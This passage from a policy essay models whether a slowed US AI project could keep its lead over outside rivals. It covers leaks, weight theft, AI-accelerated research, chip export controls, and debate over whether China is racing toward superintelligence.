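Leaks make the outsider faster. If its own research proceeds at 0.4 and it also picks up 30% of what the project learns each month, its speed rises to 0.55 and it catches up in about 12 years instead of never. If the project published everything, as the genome centres did while Celera downloaded their data, the outsider's speed would be 0.9 and it would catch up in 17 or 18 months. Leaks alone can't put it ahead, because once it has caught up there is nothing left to copy. To overtake the project,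 its own research must be faster than the project's.

A rival that steals a model's weights can erase the project's whole lead in a day. In the 23-month case, the project still leads by 3.4 months after a year. If a spy copied its best model at that point, the outsider would catch up 11 months early and be ahead a month later. An outsider with a speed of 0.4 would then start to fall behind again, unless the stolen model made the outsider's researchers much more productive. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

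AI that does AI research is the greatest threat to a slow project, because it can speed up a slow rival. Suppose the project holds itself to half of today's pace, while the outsider starts at 0.4 of today's pace and doubles its speed every year as AI takes over more of the work. The outsider would then catch up in about 22 months, whereas at constant speeds it never would. The yearly doubling is an assumption, but Anthropic's recent acceleration makes it less far-fetched than it would have seemed in 2024.

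The same acceleration makes a lead shorter in calendar time. If the outsider could move at twice today's frontier pace, it would cover a gap of seven months' progress in three and a half months. A project that planned to pause only once AI was doing most of the research might have very little time before the outsider caught up. A limit on using AI in research would have to bind outsiders too, or the project would need another way to slow them down.

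### Slowing outsiders with chip controls

Export controls on AI chips are the main way the United States can slow outsiders without their consent. For years, Chinese companies could get around the controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

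*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much losing access to chips could slow a developer. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot's speed would halve. In the worked example, halving an outsider's speed from 0.8 to 0.4 would let a half-speed project keep its lead instead of losing it after 23 months.

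That conclusion relies heavily on one report. A longer wait might produce a larger improvement, and Moonshot might find other chips or keep some of its access. Other Chinese developers may depend less on data centres abroad than Moonshot does. Better methods reduce the need for chips, but the AI systems that search for them run on chips, so controls could become more effective as companies automate their research.

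The usual objection is that export controls encourage China to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers gain the customers Nvidia can't sell to, and Beijing has another reason to subsidise domestic production. The objection is probably right over a long enough period. After Russia withheld the technology for one kind of rocket engine, India developed its own, though this took more than 20 years.

For a slow project, the objection depends on how long the controls work. Suppose they hold China to 0.4 of the frontier pace for three years, after which domestic chips let it run at the full pace, faster than it would have gone without controls. The half-speed project's lead first grows from 7 months to 10.6, then shrinks by half a month every month. China catches up after 57 months, compared with 23 without controls. Under these assumptions, the controls would backfire only if China got around them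 within about eight months.

Controls that last a few years could therefore be useful even if they make China stronger in the end. They would be a poor basis for a slowdown meant to last decades, because China would eventually have its own chips and no reason to cooperate.

Such controls are also hard to keep tight. Sematech at first made equipment makers wait a year before selling non-members any tools developed with its help. Non-members and the equipment makers objected so strongly that it dropped the rule in late 1991. Chip companies have similar reasons to want Chinese customers. The United States has loosened its controls several times, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race.

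### Is China racing?

Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and in public China does not talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence before the United States. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who calls the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying behind that story, and they benefit if the government believes regulation would help China.

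Others think it would be reckless to assume Chinese restraint. In 2024 a commission set up by the US Congress to study relations with China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence first. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete fiercely to stay ahead and could then spend part of its lead on safety. Some evidence supports their view of China. In September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, set out a path to artificial superintelligence. Chinese developers have also stayed within months of the American frontier despite years of chip controls, which takes considerable effort. The Chinese government could also be racing in secret, in which case its public statements would not reveal it.

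A slow project could lose its lead even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China's intentions. Chinese companies that wanted only to sell good products could still move at 0.8 and overtake a project running at 0.5.

It matters more whether Chinese developers could keep up their speed without a leader to follow. They learn from published American research and can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Suppose the leader's speed today is 1 and theirs is 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from their own research and 0.5 from following the leader. If the leader slowed to 0.5, the second part would halve, they would slow to 0.55, and a seven-month lead would last almost 12 years. If all their speed came from their own research, they would stay at 0.8 and the lead would last 23 months. Nobody has a good estimate of the split, and a Chinese developer that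 has copied so far might still be able to lead if it had to.

China's speed would probably also depend on how it interpreted the project. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American view of AI development as a race becomes widely accepted. A milder version of this happened in the chip industry. According to Flamm and Wang, Japan's joint chip research in the late 1970s helped inspire Sematech, which in turn strongly influenced a new set of Japanese consortia in the mid-1990s. An American-led AI project that excluded China and restricted its chips could easily prompt a Chinese national effort, which would raise k.

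A long lead is also dangerous because states have sometimes attacked first when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think a war over AI is hard to imagine while superintelligence still looks like science fiction to most leaders and both countries have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself. Chinese leaders might be unable to tell a cautious American project that was months ahead from one preparing to dominate, unless Chinese inspectors could confirm that it had slowed down.
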